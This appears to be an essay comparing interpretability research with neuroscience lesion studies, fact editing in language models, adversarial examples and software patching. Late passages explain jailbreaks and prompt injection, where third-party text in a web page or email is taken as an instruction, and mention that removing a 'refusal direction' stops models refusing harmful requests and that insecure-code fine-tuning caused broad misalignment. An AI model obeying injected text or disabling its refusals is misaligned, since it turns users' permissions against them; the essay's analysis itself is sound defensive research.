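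This argument is persuasive against the hope of explaining a whole model, but much weaker against explaining one behaviour at a time. Gao and colleagues found a circuit that determines whether a list is closed with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding tokens, so two brackets among 20 tokens give the same average as one among ten. They predicted that the model would wrongly treat long nested lists as flat, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. Here a short explanation led the researchers to an unusual case where the model fails, although they had picked the task partly because its circuit looked simple.

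The essay's survey of past results is more damaging. One popular method for highlighting the parts of an image that influenced a network's decision produced almost the same pictures after researchers randomized layers of the network. Researchers spent months finding the components behind a single task in Chinchilla, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter language model, and these components worked less well when the task's format changed slightly. DeepMind had also just reduced its work on sparse autoencoders, which did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

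Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite the fact that models can still work after losing whole layers as a strong reason to study overall patterns of activity instead of components. The experiments by Shrestha and colleagues weaken that argument, because they show that removing one particular layer can destroy a model's ability to do arithmetic. Residual networks and transformers also tolerate deletion partly because their layers add to a running total, and this tolerance would be compatible with quite specialised layers.

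Their preferred alternative, representation engineering, looks for patterns across many neurons that correspond to a trait such as honesty, and strengthens or weakens them. In practice the two approaches are closer than the essay suggests. The "toxic persona" direction is such a pattern, and Wang and colleagues found it with a sparse autoencoder, one of the tools the essay dismisses. Both approaches also share a difficulty. Li and colleagues identified the misalignment direction in a model trained on insecure code and removed it from the same base model trained on bad medical advice, but misalignment increased. A correction that works on one fine-tuned model therefore has to be tested again on the next.

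## Neuroscience: the expectation that a function sits in one place

Many of the people who study how neural networks work internally borrow their methods from neuroscience, which has been studying a complex system for much longer. Neuroscientists record from a cell while an animal sees or does different things, and they look at what people and animals can no longer do after damage to part of the brain (a lesion). The first method suggests that a cell represents faces if it responds to faces and little else, and the second suggests that an area is where the brain produces speech if a lesion there abolishes speech.

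The inference from selectivity depends on the rest of the brain using the cell's response as information about faces. The inference from lesions depends on the undamaged parts carrying on as before and on the test isolating one function. Neural networks seem ideal for both methods because a researcher can record every unit and remove any of them cleanly. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) write that it is natural to expect the removal of an important part to harm performance substantially, and they note the parallel with neuroscience. Neuroscientists have also expressed doubts about this expectation in their own field.

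### The same methods on a microprocessor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested standard neuroscience methods on a machine that engineers fully understand. They simulated all 3,510 switching transistors of the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers and games consoles. They then disabled one transistor at a time by forcing it permanently on, and checked whether the chip could still draw the first picture of each of three games.

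Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Disabling any one of another 200 stopped two games, and for 186 others it stopped only one. The transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding binary digits, and none is specific to a game, though by the usual reasoning some of those 186 would be "Donkey Kong transistors".

Recording the transistors' activity was just as misleading. Some switched at a rate that depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel drawn, although the five that Jonas and Kording show have no direct role in setting brightness. The pattern probably came from differences between stages of the game.

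Jonas and Kording warn against generalising too freely from a chip to a brain, which has far more kinds of parts and can reassign work after damage. They also say the lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation, because the transistors that mattered would then have been the ones that perform it. Removing a larger piece, such as the graphics chip, might also have shown a rough division of labour, though they would not count that as understanding.

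In Brown's parable *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, a neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows, picks out those with faulty displays and finds that they all have damaged video cards. She is right that the display needs the video card, but she still doesn't know how the computer works.

### Units that respond to one class

The simplest test of selectivity in a network is to remove the selective units. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, did this in three image networks. They adapted an index from neuroscience that compares a unit's average activity for its favourite class with its average activity for all the others:

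selectivity = (favourite − others) / (favourite + others)

A unit that averages 0.9 on cats and 0.1 on everything else scores 0.8. A unit that responds equally to every class scores 0, and one that responds to a single class scores 1. The researchers then fixed each unit's activity at zero and measured how much the test loss rose. (In the convolutional networks, a "unit" was a whole filter.)

If a network relied mostly on its selective units, removing a more selective unit would tend to do more damage. In a network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In networks trained on CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so removing the more selective units tended to do less damage. Most of that negative correlation came from the early layers, and there was no relationship in later layers. In a larger network trained on ImageNet,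 removing selective units did no more damage than removing others.

One plausible reason is that a unit can be useful to many classes. Removing a unit that responds only to cats may affect one class in ten. An edge detector responds to pictures of every class, so its class selectivity is near zero, but the whole network may rely on it. Morcos and colleagues point out that they measured selectivity for classes and not for features such as edges, so their result does not show that feature detectors are unimportant. *Selectivity considered harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) cites a 2018 study by Ukita which suggests that they are important, because removing units that responded strongly to lines at a particular angle harmed classification more than removing units with weaker preferences.

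Removing units one at a time can also make important units look unimportant. If two units do the same job, the network can lose either one without much harm. Another group confirmed the result for single units, but when it removed many units together, it found signs that selectivity was mildly helpful.

Leavitt and Morcos therefore changed the training instead of the trained network. They added a term to the loss that rewarded or penalised class selectivity, and compared the resulting networks. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports that networks did not need to learn class selectivity, and that in some cases it made them worse. However, *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) finds that class-selective units matter in the first passes through the data. It also cites evidence that encouraging selectivity protects networks against images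 deliberately altered to fool them, while discouraging it protects them against natural distortions.

A unit's selectivity is still good evidence of what information can be read from it, but it doesn't show whether the network depends on that information. Removing the unit may not show this either.

### Parts that compensate for a missing one

Each layer of a transformer has two parts. The attention part consists of several "heads", which bring in information from earlier tokens. The other part, an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), is a small network that processes each token's numbers separately. Both parts add their outputs to a running total, which the model converts after the last layer into a score for each possible next token.

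A part can affect the answer directly or through later parts. Its direct effect is what its own output adds to the score of the right token. Its total effect is how far that score falls when someone removes the part and lets the later parts respond. The total effect should usually be at least as large as the direct effect, because the removal may also disrupt later parts.

McGrath and colleagues measured both effects in a 7-billion-parameter language model, using 1,209 prompts that required factual knowledge. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller. When they removed an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer than before. Some late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the leading token, also lowered it less. At the middle layers, where the response was strongest, these two changes made up for about 70% of the loss.

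This can mislead, as in an invented example with the same percentage. The prompt is a question about where the Space Needle is, and the score for "Seattle" is the sum of four contributions.

| Contribution to the score | Intact model | Head A removed |
|---|---|---|
| Head A | 2.0 | 0 |
| Head B | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Late MLP | −0.9 | −0.3 |
| Everything else | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Total | 4.6 | 4.0 |

Head A contributed 2.0 to the score, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.6 because head B and the late MLP make up the other 1.4. Without this compensation, the odds of "Seattle" against any other token would have fallen by a factor of 7.4 instead of 1.8. Someone who looks only at the effect of the lesion will therefore think that head A matters much less than it does.

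The effects of separate lesions also do not sum to the effect of a combined lesion. Suppose that removing only head B lowers the score by 0.5 and no other component responds. Adding the two single-lesion effects, we would expect removing both heads to lower the score by 1.1. But if head B is gone too, it cannot compensate for the loss of head A. With the late MLP at −0.3, the score falls by 1.9, to 2.7.

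Brains also compensate for damage, but they do so by changing, which lets other regions take over. A damaged neural network compensates the first time it runs, while its parameters stay fixed. The model that McGrath and colleagues studied did this even though it was trained without dropout, a method that silences random units during training and so favors networks that can work without them. Dropout, which some researchers had suspected as the cause, therefore cannot be the whole explanation.

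Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that other parts of a model compensate when a single attention head is removed. This happened on ordinary text in several families of models, but the compensation was incomplete and very uneven. For the same head, the other parts might make up for almost none of the loss on one token and more than all of it on another, so no fixed correction factor can convert a lesion result into the head's direct effect.

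They also found that perhaps 30% of the compensation comes from a routine step that rescales the running total to a standard size before the model computes its final scores. Removing a head usually makes the total smaller, so the rescaling enlarges everything that remains. This part of the effect is only a division, although the usual name, "self-repair", suggests a mechanism that detects damage.

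Later layers also counteract earlier ones when nothing has been removed. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the running total. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to cancel part of what the previous one had added, with an average overlap of about −0.2. For two random directions in a model of that width, the overlap would typically be within about 0.016 of zero. The pattern was absent early in pretraining and developed later. Changing the strength of one layer's contribution also changed the next layer's correction.

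This also complicates the inference from selectivity. A researcher may find a clear feature in one layer's output even though the next layer removes much of it. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that layers add candidate features and later layers remove the unsuitable ones. The pattern was missing in GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models, so it isn't a necessary property of transformers.

### Tracing a fact

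Researchers have mainly used factual knowledge to test whether a function in a language model has a location. A fact such as "the Space Needle is in Seattle" seems like something a model could store in one place. If it did, developers could correct an outdated fact without retraining the model.

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used causal tracing to look for where GPT stores a fact. This method runs the model three times on the same prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown".

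1. In the clean run, the model predicts "Seattle", and the researchers save every activation.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle". The model loses track of the subject, and the probability of "Seattle" collapses.
3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but put back the clean activations at one token and one layer. The more the probability recovers, the more information about the answer those activations carried.

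Repeating the third run for every token and layer produces a map of which pieces restore the answer. This is the reverse of a lesion study because it damages the input instead of part of the network, so it largely avoids the problem that other parts may compensate for a missing one.

The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Restoring only the layer 15 activations at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring an MLP's contribution recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about the subject as the model processes the end of its name, and that attention in later layers copies the result to the end of the prompt.

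### Editing a fact

To test this, Meng and colleagues built an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It treats part of an MLP as a lookup table. The key is the pattern of activity that the subject's name produces, and the value is the output that the MLP's weights compute from it. Editing the model so that it places the Space Needle in Paris takes three steps.

1. Find the key, by averaging the activity at the last token of "Space Needle" over many short texts that end with the name.
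2. Find a new value, by searching for an output that makes the model predict "Paris" while changing as little as possible how it continues "Space Needle is a".
3. Change the weights so that the key produces the new value, with the least possible disturbance to other keys.

A table with two inputs and one output shows the third step. Suppose the weights are 2 and 1, so the key (0, 1) gives 1. To make it give 5, the method changes the weights to 2 and 5. The key (1, 0) still gives 2, because it does not overlap with the edited key. But the key (0.6, 0.8) does overlap, so its value rises from 2.0 to 5.2. The real method reduces these side effects by using statistics on which keys are common in Wikipedia text, but it cannot remove them all if keys overlap.

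After editing, GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, assigned the false new answer a higher probability than the true one in 99.9% of cases, and in 99.1% when the researchers rephrased the prompt. For similar subjects whose answers should have stayed the same, the true answer remained more probable in 78.9% of cases, compared with 83.0% before editing. In GPT-2 XL, edits generalised best at the token and in the range of layers that tracing had identified. Meng and colleagues took these results as evidence that they knew where and how the model stores facts.

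### Where tracing and editing part company

Tracing and editing agreed when results were averaged across facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked whether they also agreed for individual facts. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J got right and tried to edit each one at nine layers. If tracing shows where a fact is stored, editing should work best in the layers where that fact's trace is strongest.

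Tracing results did not predict how well an edit would work. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME in this model, the correlation between tracing and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. Standard methods edit layers 4 to 9, and these edits still worked for the many facts whose strongest traces were in other layers.

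These percentages partly reflect how well ROME works at almost every layer. Its average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But this is also a problem for the idea of a single location, because a successful edit at one layer can't show that the fact was stored there if editing nearly any other layer would also have worked.

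Hase and colleagues tested whether tracing would better predict editing success if they changed the editing task. They tried erasing facts, strengthening them, and training the model to give the right answer despite the noise used in tracing. Tracing helped most with the last task, but even there it explained only about 3% more of the variation in editing success.

Their explanation is that tracing shows where information about the answer passes through the model, while editing shows where a change can override that information. Because every layer adds to the same running total, a strong enough addition at one layer can outweigh what several others contribute. Meng and colleagues had themselves conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store any fact, which fits this result better than the idea that each fact has a separate location.

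As tracing suggests, editing at the last token of the subject's name works better on average than editing at other tokens. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) finds that early and middle MLPs at this token also matter most in diffusion language models, which fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Tracing therefore helps identify where in a sentence the model retrieves a fact, even though it is a poor guide to which layer to edit.

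Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, extend the criticism beyond factual knowledge. They worked out how to find the best edit to a model's internal activity at any chosen set of locations. In their example, edits at random locations could be as effective as retraining the full model to behave as desired. A successful edit at one location is therefore little evidence that the behavior is located there, unless edits elsewhere fail.

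### Knowledge neurons

Dai and colleagues had made a bolder claim in 2022, that a fact can be traced to between two and five "knowledge neurons" in the MLPs. In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024), Niu, Liu and colleagues applied the same search to grammar. In the language model BERT, it picked out one neuron for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those". Grammatical number thus appeared about as localised as facts, and in the same upper layers.

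Silencing the plural neuron made plural words less likely, but it also affected "scattered", which is not plural but occurs more often with plurals. The neuron's effect seems to reflect which words occur together more than a rule of grammar. Silencing such neurons also had little effect on the model's choice between the right and wrong word, changing it in at most 5.2% of cases. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite success rates between 1.66% and 47.86%, depending on the model and dataset.

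Niu and colleagues also tested what a ROME edit changes. After an edit, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but it still completed "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada". After another edit, the model recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". They conclude that MLPs store patterns of word use, not knowledge.

The Canadian example is weaker evidence for this than the dental one. Meng and colleagues had reported that a statement and its reverse need separate edits, so the model may store the two directions separately. The failure with a synonym in the dental example is harder to explain this way, because someone who has learned a fact about toothache would apply it to tooth pain.

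### Model editing in 2026

Finding a location in a model and then editing it is still one of the main ways to change the model's facts, according to *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026). Researchers usually check whether the edited prompt gives the new answer, whether paraphrases do too, and whether unrelated prompts keep their old answers. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) describes such measures as standard.

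Edits do worse on harder tests. For example, if an edit changes which university someone attended, the model should also change its answer about the city where they studied. In work that Niu and colleagues cite, edits passed such tests about 50% of the time, compared with about 90% for simple paraphrases. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) adds, in its survey of earlier work, that edits can fail when users ask natural questions, when the model answers freely, or when many edits follow one another.

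Long series of edits are especially damaging. *ALOE* (2026) applied up to 1,301 edits in a row to models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. On Meng and colleagues' dataset, ROME and a successor that spreads each edit over several layers lost almost all their effectiveness in two Llama models. One likely reason is that the keys overlap, so each edit slightly disturbs the others. *ALOE*'s new method kept at least 95.5% of its edits working in every test, so reliable editing may well be possible. For the reason Wang and Veitch give, its success would not show where the model originally stored the facts.

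### Localisation with better controls

Some functions do have identifiable parts. McGrath and colleagues mention induction circuits, which account for simple cases of learning from the prompt. If a text contains an unusual name such as "Zorvath Pell" and later repeats "Zorvath", an induction head finds the earlier occurrence and raises the score of the token that followed it. This description is better than "this head is for names" because it specifies an operation and lets us predict what will happen with any repeated sequence, including meaningless ones. The account of how OpenAI's sparse models match quotation marks is the same kind of description.

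Neuroscience also supplies a useful control, the functional localiser. Brains vary, so researchers first find the relevant region in each person by comparing two closely matched tasks, only one of which needs the ability in question. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) gives the example of reasoning about other minds. One set of stories involves a person with a false belief, and the control stories involve a picture containing false information. Both sets require readers to keep track of something untrue, but only the first requires them to think about a mind.

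Neuroscience's method for localising functions transfers easily to language models. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared activity on grammatical and ungrammatical sentences and selected the 1% of units whose activity differed most reliably. Different kinds of agreement, such as that between subject and verb, involved many of the same units. AlKhamissi and colleagues used a localiser from brain imaging to select language units in several models, and removing these units substantially impaired performance on linguistic tasks.

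Such a result needs a comparison, because removing any 1% of a model might do harm. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025) compared selected units with random units and the least active units in 16 models. For mathematics and reasoning about other minds, removing the least active units sometimes did more damage than removing the selected ones. The localiser's success with language therefore does not guarantee that it will work for other abilities.

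A function can also have a clear representation without sitting in one place. Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that each of 13 open chat models had a single direction in its internal activity that controlled refusal. Removing the direction largely stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. Such a direction is a pattern across all the units of a layer, like the "toxic persona" direction in GPT-4o, so a search for a single refusal neuron or layer could easily have missed it.

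## Software security: the expectation that each weakness can be found and patched

A chatbot that refuses a harmful request may comply when a user words it differently. To a security engineer, this looks like an ordinary software flaw, which an attacker can trigger with the right input. Security engineers usually handle such flaws by reproducing the problem, tracing it to the code responsible, changing that code and adding a regression test, an automatic check that fails if the flaw returns.

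### The routine at work in PHP

The PHP Foundation's *How to Contribute to PHP* (2026) describes this routine for a programming language that runs on about 70% of websites. Contributors reproduce a bug on their own computer, write a test for the correct behaviour, and then fix the bug. Security reports get the same treatment, and according to Daubois (2026), in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*, the team tries to reproduce each one before giving a verdict. Between July and mid-October 2026, the team published 15 vulnerabilities and closed 106 other reports, which either were duplicates, could not be reproduced or did not describe a vulnerability.

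On 21 October 2026 the PHP project released emergency fixes for two critical flaws that could let outsiders run their own code on a web server. Both flaws were in the code for memory management and error handling, according to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). In one, a request that ran out of memory at the wrong moment could leave behind half-prepared data, which PHP later treated as valid. The security firm Calif and OpenAI independently reported this flaw on the same day in August. OpenAI and another firm, Wiz, later reported more ways to exploit it, all with the same root cause. A patch that removes a root cause stops every attack that relies on it, including those not yet discovered.

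Even here, patching was slow and incomplete. A PHP developer had seen the first signs of the memory problem in 2024, but nobody knew of a working attack, and the security team could not agree on a fix because every option had drawbacks, such as breaking existing programs. *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* (Whittaker, 2026) reported at the end of October that the fixes had largely averted a wave of mass break-ins, though many servers were still unpatched. In November the project patched seven more critical flaws, one of which resulted from an incomplete fix in October, according to *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026).

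Still, the engineers could point to the faulty code, explain what was wrong with it and change it. They could do this because people had written it for a purpose they could state, whereas nobody wrote the parameters of a neural network.

### Five beliefs about software

Boyd Kane's essay *Why Your Boss Isn't Worried About AI* (2025) lists five beliefs that he considers true of ordinary software and dangerously false of AI. He attributes them to people who know software, without naming anyone. The table shows how well each belief holds for ordinary software and for AI.

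| Belief | Ordinary software | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities come from mistakes in the code | Mostly true, though attackers also exploit wrong settings and stolen passwords | Mostly false, because correct training code can produce exploitable behaviour |
| Careful analysis of the code will reveal the bugs | Often true, but the PHP flaws lay in public code for more than a decade | False for the training code, and only occasionally true for the trained parameters |
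| A fixed bug stays fixed | True if the fix is complete and a test protects it | Unreliable, because a model can learn to handle one input and fail on a close variant |
| The same input always gives the same result | Often true, but timing and memory can change the result | Largely a matter of settings |
| Engineers can build software to a specification | True for well-defined tasks | Rarely true, because nobody can fully specify "cat" or "harmful" |

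Kane overstates the contrast in places. Analyzing a trained network does sometimes reveal a fault. Gao and colleagues, for example, predicted from a small circuit that their model would misread long nested lists. Randomness is also a poor explanation for why models are hard to secure. A developer can remove most of it by always choosing the most probable token, but the model may still respond quite differently when one word of the prompt changes.

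His point about fixes matters most for security. If a developer trains a model to refuse one harmful prompt, a regression test can confirm that it still refuses that prompt. The test gives little information about other wordings of the prompt, because the training may not have removed any root cause they share. Researchers first studied this problem closely in networks that classify images.

### Tiny changes across 150,528 inputs

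An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. The altered photograph can look unchanged to a person, but a network that labelled the original correctly now gives a different answer with high confidence. According to the survey in *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020), the researchers who discovered this effect thought of such inputs as rare pockets in the space of possible images. Each pocket would then be something like a bug, an isolated place where the network goes wrong.

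*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) proposed a simpler explanation, which needs only addition. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, gives a classifier 150,528 inputs. Suppose each input lies between 0 and 1, and a simple classifier tells cats from dogs by a faint pattern. It adds up half of the inputs, subtracts the rest and answers "cat" if the total is positive.

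In this invented example, each input leans towards the pattern by 0.002 on average in a cat photograph, and away from it by the same amount in a dog photograph. The leaning is far too weak to see, since each input varies at random by about 0.2. But over the whole image it adds up to 150,528 × 0.002, or about 301, while the random variation mostly cancels and comes to √150,528 × 0.2, or about 78. The classifier therefore makes a mistake about once in 19,000 photographs.

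Now suppose that someone changes every input by 1/255, which is one step on the usual scale of brightness.

| Change to a typical cat photograph | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 301 | Cat |
| One step per input, in random directions | 301, give or take about 1.5 | Cat |
| One step per input, always against the pattern | −289 | Dog |

The two changes are equally invisible, but the aligned one has 388 times the effect. The effect of aligned changes grows in proportion to the number of inputs, while the effect of random changes grows only with the square root of that number. An engineer who tested the classifier with random noise would therefore find it extremely reliable.

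For a linear classifier like this one, the smallest change to an image that produces a wrong answer has a length equal to the score divided by the length of the weight vector. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) derives this result in its chapter on adversarial examples. Here the score is 301 and the weight vector has a length of 388, so the change has a length of about 0.78. A uniformly mid-grey image has a length of 194, so a change of 0.4% is enough. The change is adversarial only if the right answer stays the same, which requires the image to be further from the true boundary between cats and dogs than from the classifier's boundary.

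Over small ranges, the units in many deep networks respond linearly, so similar arithmetic can apply even though the networks are not plain sums.

### Other explanations from geometry

The number of inputs cannot fully explain adversarial examples. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* points out that linear classifiers are not always vulnerable to them, however many inputs they take. *A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (2018) argues that vulnerability depends on how close the classifier's boundary lies to the data, and shows this with images that vary in only two ways.

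Suppose a classifier receives two inputs, a and b, from each image. In the training data, a is −1 for every image in one class and 1 for every image in the other, while b is always 0. The rules "a is positive" and "a + 10b is positive" both separate the classes perfectly, but fooling the first requires changing a by 1, while changing b by 0.1 is enough to fool the second. The data contain no reason to prefer the first rule, but a penalty on large weights would favour it.

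*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) derives a limit that does not depend on the model. The paper uses an artificial task, telling apart points on two high-dimensional spheres, one inside the other. If a classifier is wrong on even a small share of the inner sphere, a typical point on that sphere has an error nearby, because in high dimensions most of a sphere's surface lies close to any region that covers a small share of it.

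If a classifier mislabels 1% of the points on a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions, the average distance from a point to the nearest error is at most about 0.10, compared with about 1.41 between two random points. Reducing the error rate to one in a million raises the limit only to about 0.21, so a developer fixing errors one at a time would have to remove 99.99% of them to double it. Gilmer and colleagues found that the distances for trained networks were close to the theoretical limit. Photographs are not spread over a sphere, so the calculation does not apply directly to image classifiers.

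### Bugs or features

Researchers disagree about whether adversarial examples are flaws at all. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that networks learn patterns that do predict the right label but that small changes can reverse. They called these patterns non-robust features. The faint pattern in the cat example is one, since it identifies cats almost perfectly but a change of one brightness step reverses it.

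Their experiment on CIFAR-10 went as follows.

1. They trained an ordinary network on the dataset.
2. They altered each training photograph slightly so that this network assigned it to a randomly chosen class. A picture of a dog might now count as a cat.
3. They labelled the picture with that class. To a person, the new dataset looked like photographs with random labels.
4. They trained a new network on this dataset alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

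The new network got 63.3% right, compared with 10% for guessing. Nothing visible in its training pictures matched their labels, so it must have learned from the faint alterations, and what it learned applied to unaltered photographs. In a harder version, each class received the label of the next class in a fixed order. A network that learned from the visible content would then have been systematically wrong on the test, but this one still got 43.7% right.

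The result contrasts with the random-label experiment by Zhang and colleagues, in which networks memorised their data and learned nothing useful. It also means that a network fooled by an adversarial example may be working as trained, because the loss rewards any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not a person can see it. A developer who removes such patterns discards real information and should expect some drop in accuracy.

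Not every adversarial example fits this account. Nakkiran replied in 2019 by constructing some that fooled a network, but a new network trained on them learned nothing useful about ordinary images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in a particular set of weights. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) complicates the account further by arguing that many non-robust features are entangled with robust ones, so a pattern that looks meaningless on its own may be a small piece of something a person would recognise.

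The title of Ilyas and colleagues' article is therefore too absolute, but their experiment is strong evidence that many adversarial examples exploit useful patterns. This may also explain why an image that fools one network often fools another, since both have learned the same patterns from similar data. If every failure were a separate bug, such shared failures would be a strange coincidence.

### Image defences on re-examination

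Researchers proposed many defences, but most were later defeated. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine that a leading conference had just accepted. Seven worked mainly by making it harder to compute which small changes to an input would fool the network, but such changes still existed. The paper's attacks fully defeated six of these seven defences and partly defeated the other. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) defeated 13 more, although the designers of those defences had generally tried to test them against attackers who knew how they worked.

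Adversarial training, which Madry and colleagues developed into a standard defence, has held up much better. It involves searching for harmful alterations to the training images and teaching the network to label the altered images correctly. Training then takes several times as much computation, because finding each altered image requires extra gradient calculations.

Researchers measure a network's resistance to attack by its robust accuracy, the share of test images it still labels correctly when an attacker may change every pixel value by up to a fixed amount. On CIFAR-10 the usual limit is 8/255 of the pixel range. An ordinary network labels more than 95% of unaltered images correctly but close to none under attack. Madry and colleagues' network from 2018 has a robust accuracy of about 44%. In 2024 Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.7%, with 93.7% on unaltered images, by scaling up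 both the network and its training data. They estimated that human robust accuracy would level off near 90%, partly because some of the altered images no longer clearly show their original class.

This is substantial progress, but it does not resemble a patch. The network still fails on more than a quarter of the images, in a dataset with only ten classes, and that figure applies to only one kind of alteration. A network trained against small changes in brightness may still fail if someone rotates the image or puts a sticker on the object.

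### Prompt injection and SQL injection

Language models have two related weaknesses. In a jailbreak, a user gets a model to do something that its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, a model treats text from a third party, such as a web page or an email, as an instruction from its user or developer. Prompt injection matters most for models that act on a user's behalf, because whoever wrote the text can then misuse the user's permissions.

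Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, one of the best-known weaknesses of websites, and the comparison has misled people. In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published a warning about the comparison. Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection* reports the agency's concern that many users were putting their systems at risk by comparing the two. ADS's *NCSC warns mistaking AI vulnerability could lead to large-scale breaches* (2025) describes the warning as addressed to cyber security professionals. The NCSC named no one who had made the mistake, but its warning is still stronger evidence that people make it than an inference from textbooks would be.

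SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. Suppose a website looks up customers by surname and builds each command by pasting the surname between two single quotation marks. If a customer is called O'Brien, the database treats the apostrophe as the closing quotation mark and tries to parse "Brien" as part of the command. This only causes an error message, but the same weakness lets a visitor change what the database does by typing certain text into a form.

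Parameterised queries solve this problem. The website first sends the command with an empty slot for the surname, and the database parses it. The website then sends the surname, and the database puts it in the slot. Because the command has already been parsed, the surname cannot change the command's meaning, whatever characters it contains. Programmers therefore do not need a list of dangerous surnames, and an attacker gains nothing by trying many different ones.

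A language model has no separate slot for data. It receives the developer's rules, the user's request and the contents of a web page as one sequence of tokens, and processes them all through the same layers to predict the next token. Developers can mark where each part begins, but the marks are also input, and training determines how much they affect the output. The NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025) lists several defences, such as marking data for the model and training it to prioritise real instructions. In the agency's view, all of them try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not inherently make one.

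Language models also face a difficulty that databases do not, because the same sentence can be data or an instruction depending on what the user asks for. Suppose an accountant emails a client to ask for an invoice by Friday. If the client tells an assistant to summarise the email, the assistant should only report the request. If the client tells it to do whatever the accountant needs, the assistant should follow the request. People want language models to act on what they read, so no rule about the form of a text can determine in advance whether it is a command.

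The NCSC may be too pessimistic about future designs. In *ASIDE* (2025), Zverev and colleagues gave each token a different internal representation depending on whether it belonged to the instructions or the data, which made models better at keeping the two apart. But the model still learns from examples how to use the difference, so the separation isn't guaranteed.

A tendency gives much weaker protection against someone who can keep trying. If a defence stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker has a 63% chance of getting through at least once in 100 attempts, and a 99% chance in 500.

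### Why patches for models are partial

Jailbreaks are also hard to patch because of how models are trained. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) argues that safety training covers a narrower range of text than pretraining does, so a model can understand a request in a form it never learned to refuse. The paper also points out that developers train models both to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests, and that these aims can conflict. Adding refusals to the training data for each new jailbreak doesn't remove either cause.

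*Securing AI* (2022), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compared machine learning with ordinary software from the perspective of people who report and repair vulnerabilities. It found that patches for machine learning systems often fix a vulnerability only partly, and are expensive or substantially reduce performance. Adversarial training does both. Changing a model's parameters can also affect behavior unrelated to the weakness. For example, some models became broadly misaligned after training on insecure code.

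Everyone who installs a PHP update gets the same corrected code, so one test result applies to all users. But companies that adapt a language model to their own data each end up with slightly different parameters. CSET notes that a weakness may then affect one user's version but not another's, which makes it harder to verify that either the original or the adapted model is secure. It recommends telling both users and vendors about vulnerabilities, since users will have to make more of the security decisions.

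CSET also described attacks on machine learning as brittle and more useful as warnings than as real threats, partly because laboratory tests ignored conditions such as changing light. This finding was reasonable for systems that use cameras, but it has aged less well than the other. Text reaches a language model exactly as its author wrote it, so attacks on chatbots do not face that obstacle.

An AI product also contains ordinary software, including the programs that run the model, store conversations and connect it to other services. CSET counts bugs in this software among the ways to attack a machine learning system. The usual routine of finding and patching bugs still applies here, and a company that neglected it because "AI is different" would be making the opposite mistake.

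### Security principles that transfer

Patching is only one part of software security. Engineers have long assumed that some flaws will remain, and they have ways to limit the damage that don't require understanding the faulty component.

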